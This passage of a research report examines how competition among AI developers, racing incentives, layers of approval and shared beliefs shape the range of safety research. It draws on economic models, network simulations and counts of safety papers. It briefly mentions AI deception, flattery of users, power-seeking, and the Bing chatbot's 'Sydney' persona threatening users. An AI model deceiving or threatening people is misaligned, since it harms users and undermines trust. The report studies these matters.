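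The minimum will differ between directions. One researcher might be able to develop a mathematical argument alone, but testing an oversight method on the largest models takes a lot of computing power. If every direction needed 1 unit, the four developers could fund 24 and the single developer 40, so only the total would matter. But none of the four could fund a direction that needed 10 units, even though together they spend 24 on safety. Dividing the industry therefore first removes the directions that need the most resources.

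Four developers might also attract more money than one. If they still spent 24% on safety, each would need about 42 units to fund two directions. The industry would have to be two thirds larger to match the single developer's eight directions.

### Why rivals put more into speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build a powerful AI system in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each firm can sacrifice safety to improve its chance of winning. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster, which hurts all firms equally. When one firm cuts safety, its rivals have a reason to do the same. The result also depends on what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity, or how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster.

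In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study how the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects the way each divides scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, splitting it among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

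One reason is that speed is worth more to a developer with more rivals. Suppose a developer's chance of arriving first equals its share of all spending on speed. If it has one rival that spends the same amount, spending 10% more raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With three such rivals, its chance rises from 25% to 26.8%, a relative gain of about 7%. A developer with no rivals gains nothing by spending more, because it is certain to be first.

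A simple formula, much cruder than a full model of the race, shows what this can do to safety budgets. Let a developer spend x on speed and s on safety, and let X be the whole industry's spending on speed. Its expected profit is proportional to

(x/X) · xᵇ · sᵃ.

The first term is its chance of arriving first. The second is the benefit of a faster or better product, which it gets even without rivals, and the third is the chance that the product is safe. If n equal developers each choose the most profitable split, they spend this share on safety:

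a / (a + b + 1 − 1/n).

With a at 0.45 and b at 0.675, the formula gives the 40% and 24% in the first example. The industry again has 100 units, and each direction needs 5:

| Developers | Share spent on safety | Safety budget of each | Most directions covered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 40.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 28% | 13.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 8.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 24% | 6.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.7 | 0 |

Most of the drop in the safety share happens when the first rival enters. After that, the share hardly changes, but each developer's budget keeps shrinking. With five developers, each falls just short of the minimum needed to fund a direction, so none is funded, although their combined 23 units would pay for four. Real research directions do not have such sharp minimums, and real developers differ in size, so the decline would be more gradual.

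Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that, beyond a certain number of firms, the race continues even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that builds it. Dziuda explains that this happens "because other firms are racing" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

For example, suppose the winner gains 100 if AGI is safe, and every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe. The winner can then expect a loss whenever the chance of catastrophe is above one third. At 40%, the expected loss is 20 (60 − 80), so each firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out while its rivals continued could expect to lose 80, so each firm stays in.

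### Would more resources help?

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make AGI safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when there are so many that they race despite a negative expected value.

A plausible explanation is that the value of delay changes sign at that point. When AGI has a positive expected value, a firm hurries partly to get the benefits sooner. If every firm has more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so each firm gains less from hurrying and may put more into safety. When the expected value is negative, a firm has a reason to hold back, because delay postpones the expected loss. Giving every firm more resources weakens that reason, because a firm can delay AGI less when its rivals are faster. Extra money for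 developers could therefore fund more directions in safety research in a concentrated industry but might not in a crowded one.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask a similar question about the price of computing power. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance p and safety s are

p = BXₚᵝ and s = AXₛᵅp⁻ᶿ.

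Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing power used for performance and safety, while A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The variable s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so an s of 4 means an 80% chance.

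Suppose cheaper computing power leads a developer to double both amounts. This multiplies s by 2 to the power of α − θβ. If α, β and θ are all 0.5, an 80% chance of avoiding disaster rises to 83%. If θ is 1.5 instead, the chance falls to 77%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing power improves safety only if θ is less than α/β.

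Subsidizing computing power for just one developer may reduce safety if the subsidy is small, but a large enough subsidy leaves the other developers practically unable to compete. The favoured developer can then stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This is the strongest support in these models for a dominant developer, but it requires an enormous advantage. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely.

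### Does speed come at the expense of safety or of customers?

If developers can spend resources only on speed or safety, spending more on one means spending less on the other. In Gan's model of racing developers, they also use computing power to serve customers. Each developer puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety and divides the rest between serving customers and research on more capable models.

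The model covers a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides whether another month of delay would remove enough danger to be worth it. With N developers, the month has to reduce the total danger ahead by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The discount rate r measures how much value is lost by waiting. It is multiplied by N because each developer considers only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the chance of winning that a developer gives up by arriving a month later. In this term, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value.

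In Gan's main example, this threshold is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. As the number of developers goes from two to three to four, the share of computing power that each puts into capability research rises from 11% to 50% to 95%. The share left for customers falls from 84% to 45% to nothing, while safety stays at 5%. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate what real developers would do.

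Gan fixes safety's share in advance, so the model does not show that developers would protect safety in this way. Gan points out that serving customers earns nothing in the model, so a developer free to choose would move the computing power it uses to serve them into safety. A real developer needs its customers' money and might cut safety first.

Gan's model also differs in that each new developer brings its own computing power, so the industry grows. If every developer has 100 units and uses 5 for safety, adding a fourth developer raises the number of directions the industry can support from three to four.

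But a faster race leaves less time for research. Three racing developers get through the period in 18 months. If they chose one common pace to maximize their joint profits, they would take 69 months. With the same 5% share, they would build up almost four times as much safety knowledge by the end. Suppose each developer can fund one direction at a time and needs a year to find out whether it works. It could finish one direction in 18 months and five in 69 months. A slower race could therefore increase variety even if safety budgets stayed the same.

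In Gan's model, forcing developers to spend more on safety also leads them to spend more on capability research, which weakens the effect. When the safety share of all three developers rises from 5% to 25%, they raise their capability spending from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If each developer has 100 units and each safety research direction needs 5, each developer can fund five directions instead of one, but by Gan's formula they would have about 16 months for this research instead of 18.

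Timing also matters for a single developer. In the companion paper on dividing computing power, Gan finds that a developer should give safety research the most computing power, relative to customers, at the start. The ratio should then fall by at least 10% a month as long as both receive computing power. This pattern could reverse only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period, perhaps because AI took over much of the work. Funding late in a race is therefore a poor substitute for an early start, especially for directions that take years to develop.

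### Can rivals slow down without an agreement?

More rivals do not always make a race faster, because each firm also has a reason to avoid a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leader's capability is above it.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. The firms' top speed is 1, and the threshold rises at a speed of g. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ, both firms do better by keeping pace with the threshold than by racing together when

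λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20% and g is one half. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow by 5%. Holding back is better for both if the risk is above 5% a year. But a firm that raced while its rival held back would increase its profit by 20% a year, so each is tempted to race.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

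Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely. If g rises to 0.8 in the example, the risk at which holding back becomes better for both firms falls from 5% to 2%. But the model takes safety progress as given, so neither firm can speed it up by funding another direction. If developers could speed it up, productive safety research might slow the race and leave more time for further research. Likewise, a race that leaves too few resources for safety research could make restraint less likely, which would leave even fewer resources for that research.

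An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), compares two rivals with a monopolist. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good. The rivals always go at least as far as a monopolist would. They go no further if they see each other's decisions immediately and neither firm's progress changes the percentage by which further progress would raise the other's profit. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes.

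### One kind of safety research

None of these models includes more than one direction of safety research. Armstrong and colleagues give each firm a single level of safety, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm a single safety budget. Gan's model has one stock of knowledge, and Jensen and colleagues' model has one safety output per developer. One of Fudenberg and Koh's papers has a threshold that rises by itself, and the other has no safety research. The number of directions in the examples above therefore comes from the minimum budget added to the models.

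Gan's model would need a further change to include such a minimum. In the model, safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power that a developer devotes to safety, not the amount, so a tiny developer that devotes 5% learns as much as a huge one that does the same. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power.

The models include only one kind of safety research, so they also cannot show which directions a race would cut first. Developers would probably cut exploratory work before reliability research, which helps them sell their next product. In the first example, all four competitors might spend their 6 units on reliability and cover one direction instead of four.

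A narrow range of approaches could also make the race worse. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose whether to release an AI system now or test it first. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, which matters more if its rival's system also turns out to be safe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, both are safe 64% of the time when the outcomes are independent, but 80% of the time when the systems always succeed or fail together. Firms therefore gain more from releasing first when the outcomes are linked. Choi and colleagues find that similar technologies make a premature release more likely, so developers that relied on different safety methods might be under less pressure to rush.

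The same paper describes a case where competition delays release. If the systems are similar and testing is unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

### Why competitors might spend more on safety

A developer without rivals might spend much less on safety than the 40% assumed in the first example. It cannot lose customers to a safer competitor, and the replacement effect reduces what it gains from an improvement. If it spent 15%, it could fund three directions, fewer than the four that competitors spending 24% could cover. Customers also have less power to discipline a dominant developer, so regulators may need to enforce safety standards, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* argues.

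A developer without rivals may still release its system before it is safe. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist's timing matches society's interests only when the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' gain to its own profit. If it pays for a fifth of the harm, the first ratio is four to one, so its customers' gain would have to be four times its profit. If they gain less, the monopolist has an incentive to release too early.

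Developers can also compete on safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are capable and safe. RAND similarly suggests that if damaging incidents become more common, firms that manage AI risks well may gain a strategic advantage.

To include this effect in the earlier formula, suppose a developer's chance of winning depends on both speed and safety, and a 1% increase in safety spending helps as much as a k% increase in speed spending. A single developer still spends 40% on safety. Competitors spend more than that if k is above two thirds. But four competitors reach 60%, the share they need to fund more than eight directions, only when k is at least 2.25, so customers would have to care much more about safety than about speed.

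Competition may also leave firms with less money to spend. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers an AI provider that supplies competing firms. Competition encourages these firms to invest in safety but lowers the profits that pay for it. The provider's own investment makes all of them safer, so its return grows with the number of firms supplied. A single developer might therefore have a strong reason to invest in safety if many competing businesses used its system.

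Even four competitors that each spent 60% on safety would cover only three directions if they all worked on the three that customers notice most.

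## Do shared beliefs and internal approval narrow the range?

Even a developer with enough money for many safety research directions has to choose among them, and the people choosing will reject some good ideas and approve some bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argue that the way an organization arranges its decision makers affects which of these mistakes it makes. They compare two extremes, a hierarchy in which every level has to approve a project and a polyarchy in which one approval is enough.

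A company in which a team leader and a research director must both approve an idea is a hierarchy. Several competing developers together work more like a polyarchy, because if one developer rejects an idea, the researcher can take it to another.

Suppose each evaluator approves a good direction 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. A hierarchy with two levels that must both approve will pass 36% of good directions (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% of bad ones. If there are instead three independent developers, any of which may go ahead, all three reject a good direction only about 6% of the time (0.4³). At least one therefore approves 94% of good directions, but at least one also approves 78% of bad ones.

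The table applies these rates to 100 proposals, 20 of them good. It also includes a committee in which two of three members must agree, a kind of organization that Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*.

| Who must approve | Good directions approved | Bad directions approved | Total approved out of 100 | Share of these that are good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
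| One evaluator | 60% | 40% | 44 | 27% |
| Both levels of a hierarchy | 36% | 16% | 20 | 36% |
| Two members of a committee of three | 65% | 35% | 41 | 32% |
| Any of three developers with one evaluator each | 94% | 78% | 81 | 23% |
| Any of three developers with two levels each | 74% | 41% | 47 | 31% |

Three developers, each with one evaluator, find the most good directions but also spend the most on bad ones. They fund about 61 more directions than the single two-level hierarchy to gain 11 or 12 more good ones. If each direction costs 5 and a good one has a 10% chance of success, each extra success costs about 270. That assumes only one developer takes up each direction. If each developer funded everything it approved, two or more would work on 65% of the good directions, and the cost would be higher.

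Careful vetting inside each company does not have to narrow the industry's range much. Three developers that each require two approvals find more good directions than one developer with a single evaluator, and approve almost the same share of bad ones.

Each layer of approval filters out a larger share of unusual ideas than of conventional ones. Suppose each evaluator approves 90% of good directions that look conventional but only 30% of those that look odd. After two layers, 81% of the conventional directions and 9% of the odd ones would remain. After three, 73% of the conventional directions and 3% of the odd ones would remain. If three independent developers had one evaluator each, at least one developer would approve almost all the conventional directions and 66% of the odd ones.

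A single developer could get the same benefit by giving three research leaders their own budgets and letting any one of them approve a project. It would also have to choose leaders who disagree with each other and avoid overruling them.

### When do firms add layers of approval?

Farrell and colleagues add this kind of vetting to their model of research under price competition. Bad projects never succeed, and good ones succeed 10% of the time. One proposal in five is good, evaluators have the same 60% and 40% approval rates, each project costs 5, and the prize is 300. The total number of projects still doesn't depend on the number of firms, provided that every firm has the same number of levels. Solving their equations, with fractions of a project allowed, gives these results:

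| Levels of approval | Approved projects that are good | Projects if evaluation is free | Chance of at least one success | Projects if each evaluation costs 0.8 | Chance of at least one success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 27% | 18.8 | 41% | 7.6 | 19% |
| 2 | 36% | 22.0 | 55% | 1.1 | 4% |
| 3 | 46% | 22.6 | 65% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 22.0 | 72% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 65% | 21.2 | 76% | 0 | 0% |

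When evaluation is free, a fourth and fifth level reduce the number of projects, so the industry tries fewer directions, but they still raise the chance that at least one works. Each approved project is more likely to work, so fewer are needed before another would probably be redundant. Farrell and colleagues prove that better selection always raises the chance of at least one success if it doesn't add to the cost of a project.

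Costly evaluation reverses this. A firm with two levels has to consider five proposals, on average, for every one it approves. That takes 7.2 evaluations, which cost 5.76, more than the research itself. With three levels, evaluation costs so much that firms do no research.

Firms also choose how many levels to have. If each level has a fixed cost, a firm with more to gain from success will have at least as many levels as one with less to gain, because it runs more projects and can spread the cost over them. In the example, adding a second level lets a firm reach the same chance of success with about a quarter fewer projects. A firm with 40 projects could drop 10 and save 50, while one with eight could drop two and save 10. If the second level costs 20, only the larger firm will add it.

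Farrell and colleagues conclude that firms in their cartel model have more levels when there are fewer firms, because each firm then has a larger market share and more to gain. They suggest the same holds for firms with large market shares in general, though they call part of the argument heuristic. A dominant developer might therefore vet safety research more heavily than small rivals would, but it would have less reason to add levels if the replacement effect left it with little to gain from that research.

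Heavy vetting looks better in this model than it would in safety research. The model has an endless supply of proposals, so a firm that rejects a good one can always find another. Farrell and colleagues note that mistaken rejections would do more harm if good projects were scarce. If safety research has only a few dozen plausible directions, rejecting 64% of the good ones through two levels of approval could be a serious loss.

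Vetting also helps only if evaluators can tell good directions from bad ones. If they approved half of the good directions and half of the bad ones, a second level of approval would halve the number of directions without improving their average quality. In a young field, where nobody has yet seen a direction succeed, evaluators may not choose much better than chance.

Managers and researchers may also disagree about what counts as a good project. Farrell and colleagues describe research staff who propose projects that interest them but have no commercial promise, so managers have reason to think fewer proposals are worth funding. In safety research, some of those proposals might prevent harm to people who will never be customers, and a manager who rejects them may still be judging their commercial value correctly.

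### When everyone sees the same early results

Researchers who start with different opinions may learn from each other and agree too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal.

In the simulations, up to ten researchers choose between an established method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They don't know whether the new method's success rate is 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of the method they currently prefer, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the researchers they are in contact with. Researchers learn nothing about the new method from trying the established one, so if everyone gives up on the new method, nobody will learn that it was better.

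Suppose ten researchers all think there is a 55% chance that the new method is better. One has bad luck and sees it work in only 470 of 1,000 trials, while the others see it work in half of theirs. Anyone who sees the unlucky result lowers their estimate to 49% and returns to the established method. If all ten are in contact, they all abandon the new method. If they form a ring in which each hears only from two neighbours, three abandon it and seven carry on. Their results can later change the other three's minds.

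In Zollman's model, communities with more contact settled on a method sooner but were less likely to settle on the right one. In a later version, strong initial convictions could also keep a community from giving up on a method too soon. His example of giving up too soon was research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the human stomach, researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers, though it turned out to be right. Other philosophers dispute that too much communication was to blame.

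The benefit of less contact depends heavily on the values used in the simulations. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran them with a wider range. With ten researchers, a ring was less than two percentage points more likely to reach the right answer when the new method worked 51% of the time, and it had no advantage at 52.5%. At a success rate of 50.1%, a batch of 1,000 trials makes the better method look worse about 46% of the time, compared with about 5% at 52.5%.

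Larger communities also have less to gain from limiting contact. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, communities in full contact found the better method 99.1% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Communities arranged in a ring always found it but needed 1,977 rounds. In *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), most simulated networks did not agree on the wrong answer, which the paper similarly attributes to their size.

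Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less contact between researchers helps only when there are few of them, little data in each round, and little difference between the methods. Parts of safety research may meet these conditions. Only a few developers can run experiments on the largest models, the experiments are expensive, and a result on today's systems may be weak evidence of whether a method will work on future ones.

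However, a simulated researcher uses only one method at a time, while a developer can leave one team working on an idea that most of its staff doubt. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a related model in which researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. If they do this often enough, communities whose members have more contact do better. A developer with a small protected budget for unpopular directions could therefore share results quickly without much risk of losing a good idea.

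How quickly people react to early results may matter more here than the number of developers. A single developer whose teams all see the same data and follow the same leader resembles Zollman's fully connected community, but so do five developers that read each other's papers immediately and move their staff to whatever looks promising.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that firms repeat dead ends when they keep failures secret. In that model, a failure proves that a direction is hopeless, so everyone should hear about it, whereas in Zollman's model early results can be misleading. Developers could reduce both problems by publishing their failures and stating how strong the evidence is, so that others don't treat one disappointing experiment as proof.

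### How independent are developers' judgments?

The 94% figure for three developers holds only if each judges independently. If all three always reached the same verdict, they would approve 60% of good directions, the same share as one developer. If they followed a common view on half of all directions and judged the rest independently, the chance that all three reject a good direction would be 23%, compared with 6% if they were fully independent. They would then find good directions about as often as 1.6 independent developers.

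*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) argues that scientists who share problems, data, methods and collaborators become less independent. Their results then tend to agree partly because the scientists make the same assumptions, and the agreement makes them overconfident. Scientists can't simply avoid this, because they need some common training and methods to understand and trust each other's work.

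Duede and Evans give an example from AI itself. Early researchers succeeded with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, in tasks such as playing chess and proving theorems, and this drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. Symbolic methods suited the computers of the time, while neural networks needed far more data and computing power. Preferring symbolic methods was reasonable given what researchers could test, but it was a poor guide to which approach would eventually work better. Safety researchers could make a similar mistake if they favour methods that are easy to demonstrate on current models.

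The argument concerns science in general, and Duede and Evans did not study AI developers. Still, several of the influences they describe probably apply.

**Literature and benchmarks.** Researchers at different developers read many of the same papers and can test their methods on the same public benchmarks. Duede and Evans warn that openly shared code and data can become a standard that crowds out equally promising alternatives. A research direction that does badly on a popular benchmark may look weak to every developer, even if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

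**Training and staff movement.** People who learned the field from the same teachers or colleagues may agree on which projects look promising. They take these views with them when they change jobs or start a new developer, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. But movement can also preserve an idea, because a researcher whose managers reject a project may find a more receptive employer. The overall effect depends on whether people move to pursue something different or to do the same work elsewhere.

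Investors or donors who support several organizations can spread their own view of which problems matter. Duede and Evans worry that funders with limited money will drop projects that seem redundant or slow to show results. They propose a competition policy for science, under which funders would ensure that researchers approach important questions in several ways.

When a leading life scientist dies prematurely, former collaborators contribute less to the scientist's field, while outsiders contribute more and often take it in new directions. This suggests that a prominent person can hold back other approaches without owning or forbidding anything. A respected safety researcher might have the same effect across several companies, so separate ownership alone would not guarantee that the companies judge research independently.

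### Research by AI agents

AI agents may soon do much of the work of proposing and testing safety methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tested agents in conditions close to Zollman's fully connected community. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten failures, such as deception and flattering the user. They all ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the same survey of earlier research and posted their results to a shared forum and leaderboard.

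As described earlier, the agents' ideas became slightly less varied over time, but their scores kept rising, and broader exploration was not associated with better performance. This may be because benchmarks scored each method soon after training. Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations suggest that close contact does little harm when a better method is easy to recognize.

The study also tested whether people could improve the search by choosing where it started. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas. Thirty runs each began with one of these ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own starting points. The human starting points did not improve performance. But agents given a human idea could drop it after a fair try, and all the agents had read the same literature.

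On every failure for which people had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human method. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Many attempts can make up for a lack of variety when a test reliably identifies the best attempt.

Agents normally had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, each measuring the same failure in a different way. When they worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize. A developer that uses agents might therefore gain more from a wider range of tests than from a wider range of proposals, at least for failures it already knows how to measure.

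Many alignment problems have no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research is riskier for tasks where success is hard to define and people's judgments are systematically wrong. One of these tasks is deciding how to divide resources among research directions and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. If agents took over this task, people might not notice the range becoming too narrow.

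Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' work to be more correlated than human work, because agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods. Ten agents could then produce ten studies with the same hidden error, and people who treated the studies as independent would be too confident that a system was safe. Human researchers share biases too, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much worse the problem would be with agents.

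The experiment with ten failures doesn't settle whether language models' research ideas are unusually similar either. It measured how spread out the agents' proposals were, and a fair comparison would need the same measure for a similar number of human proposals on the same problems. Duede and Evans expect students who all use ChatGPT for the same assignment to write more similar essays, and see a risk of similar narrowing in science. But they also describe AI methods designed to avoid ideas human scientists were already likely to pursue, and these methods found possibilities people might not have explored until much later. Developers could try giving their agents a similar instruction.

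If every developer relied on similar agents to choose projects, adding another developer would bring less new judgment than it does when people choose. Using models from different companies might help, but the earlier finding that such models tend to choose the same wrong answers suggests the benefit would be limited.

Agents could also widen the range by making research cheaper. In the experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding computing power for its experiments, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If the cost of a project in Farrell and colleagues' example fell from 5 to 0.5 while each evaluation still cost 0.8, firms with one level of approval would run about 47 projects and have a 72% chance of at least one success. Firms that skipped approval would run about 124 and have a 92% chance, because trying an idea would cost less than evaluating it. Skipping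 approval would make sense mainly for experiments on small models, since tests on the largest ones would still use too much computing power to run without it.

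## What do the developers' safety portfolios look like?

Economic models can suggest how competitors might divide up safety research, but finding out what they actually do requires records of their work. These records suggest that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap heavily in a few popular directions and differ in some rarer ones. There is little public evidence that other developers pursue any direction that these three do not.

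The most detailed survey is still the one by Delaney and colleagues, who found 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 and assigned each to the research direction that fit it best. Thirty-one were about enhancing human feedback, 19 about mechanistic interpretability, ten about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. Three were about power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to gather money or influence as a means to its goals, and three about making systems honest. Two were about safety by design, which looks for ways to build AI that is safer from the start, and two about unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model. One was about model organisms. None fit AI control or multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from interactions between AI systems.

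The four most popular directions account for 86% of the 80 papers. A common measure of concentration is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of each direction. It is 4.2 for these papers, about the same as if they were spread evenly over four directions. An even spread over all eleven would give 11.

The companies favoured different research areas. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 or 19 interpretability papers (the survey gives both totals). It also pioneered research on model organisms, while DeepMind published on unlearning. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's focus on interpretability may reflect its values and history more than the incentives companies generally face. If so, the variety of the industry's research depends partly on who founded and joined each company, not only on the number of companies.

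### What would a company gain from each direction?

Delaney and colleagues also assessed how far each research direction would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They found strong incentives for enhancing human feedback, because it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. These incentives apply mainly to methods that already work. Debate between AI systems might take years to become useful, so the researchers expected companies to do less research on it.

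Companies also profit from robustness, since they cannot sell AI for surgery or driverless cars unless it is reliable. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on a persona called Sydney and threatened users. Honest systems would also be more useful, because they would give fewer false answers. Safety evaluations help a company satisfy regulators, but the company also has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass.

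Companies' incentives to fund interpretability research are more mixed. Few customers would notice progress, but the work might attract skilled researchers and help a company build better models. A company might also worry that better tools would lead regulators to require explanations of how its systems make decisions.

Companies have the least to gain from research on model organisms. Showing that a model can deceive people might alarm the public and encourage regulation. It could also count against the company in court if a released product later failed in a way its researchers had predicted. Research on power-seeking could make AI agents less useful by limiting how they pursue goals. In multi-agent failures, it may be unclear whose system was responsible, so each company has less to fear from them. Safety by design could mean abandoning the technology that companies already sell.

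These assessments fit the paper counts fairly well, but the same people made both, so the match is weak evidence that incentives determine research. Delaney and colleagues also used the assessments to predict that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would remain neglected, and that companies would do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

### Criticisms of the count

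Several researchers criticized the survey in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong forum post that shared it. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the survey missed about half of the company's interpretability work. He listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a looser definition, and two blog posts that he considered as substantial as some of the Anthropic posts included. Adding all seven to the survey's 19 interpretability papers would lower Anthropic's share from 63% to 46%.

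One of the survey's authors replied that neither of its search methods had found the missing papers, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently. The survey also let each company decide what counted as a paper. It included Anthropic's "Circuits Updates" because Anthropic's website called them papers, which may have made Anthropic's output look larger than Google DeepMind's.

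Conmy also objected that "enhancing human feedback" covered almost any paper about aligning a model after its initial training. The breadth of a category greatly affects measured variety. Dividing those 31 papers evenly among three narrower directions would raise the concentration score from 4.2 to 7.2 without any change in the research.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the main paper on AI control, argued that counting papers is a poor method. He thought research outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety overall. Stein-Perlman noted that a count ignores the quality of the papers and leaves out valuable work that never becomes a paper. Another commenter asked why the survey didn't list control as a neglected direction, since it had no papers and few obvious incentives. Delaney and colleagues had argued that companies would take it up if outside researchers showed it was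 promising.

### Newer counts

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers more organizations and a broader subject. It examines 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as research on safety or reliability.

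They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Of the companies' papers, 4% dealt with risks that arise when models are in use, such as medical errors, misinformation and manipulation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted six company papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behavior, and none on people becoming addicted to AI or forming relationships with it.

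These gaps suggest that five companies can overlook the same problems, though not all of the problems involve large-scale harm. Universities did only slightly better, so commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely catastrophes, and they believe this philosophy spread from AI companies to universities. Their search may exaggerate the gaps because it used a short list of keywords and would miss a paper that described the same risk in other words.

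*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) measured how much of each company's published research is about safety, using a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share rose over time at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic.

The fall may not be real. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate website that Finke did not include. Others noted that developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders cannot tell what fraction of all their research goes to safety. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Finke's results are therefore weak evidence of how much the companies spend on safety, and they do not measure the variety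 of that research.

A much larger count shows that the popular directions are also popular outside the companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, of which 2,328 are about AI safety. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of these, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, so the three developers contributed to at most a tenth of the safety papers.

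The count divides safety research into 17 areas. Interpretability has 657 papers and alignment training 457, while control has nine and model organisms five. The papers score 6.1 out of a possible 17 on the concentration measure. Hundreds of researchers with different employers have therefore left the same gaps as the developers, which makes it less likely that one more developer would fill them. But the gaps may be smaller than they look, because much safety research appears only in blog posts, reports and workshop papers.

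### Plans and teams in 2025 and 2026

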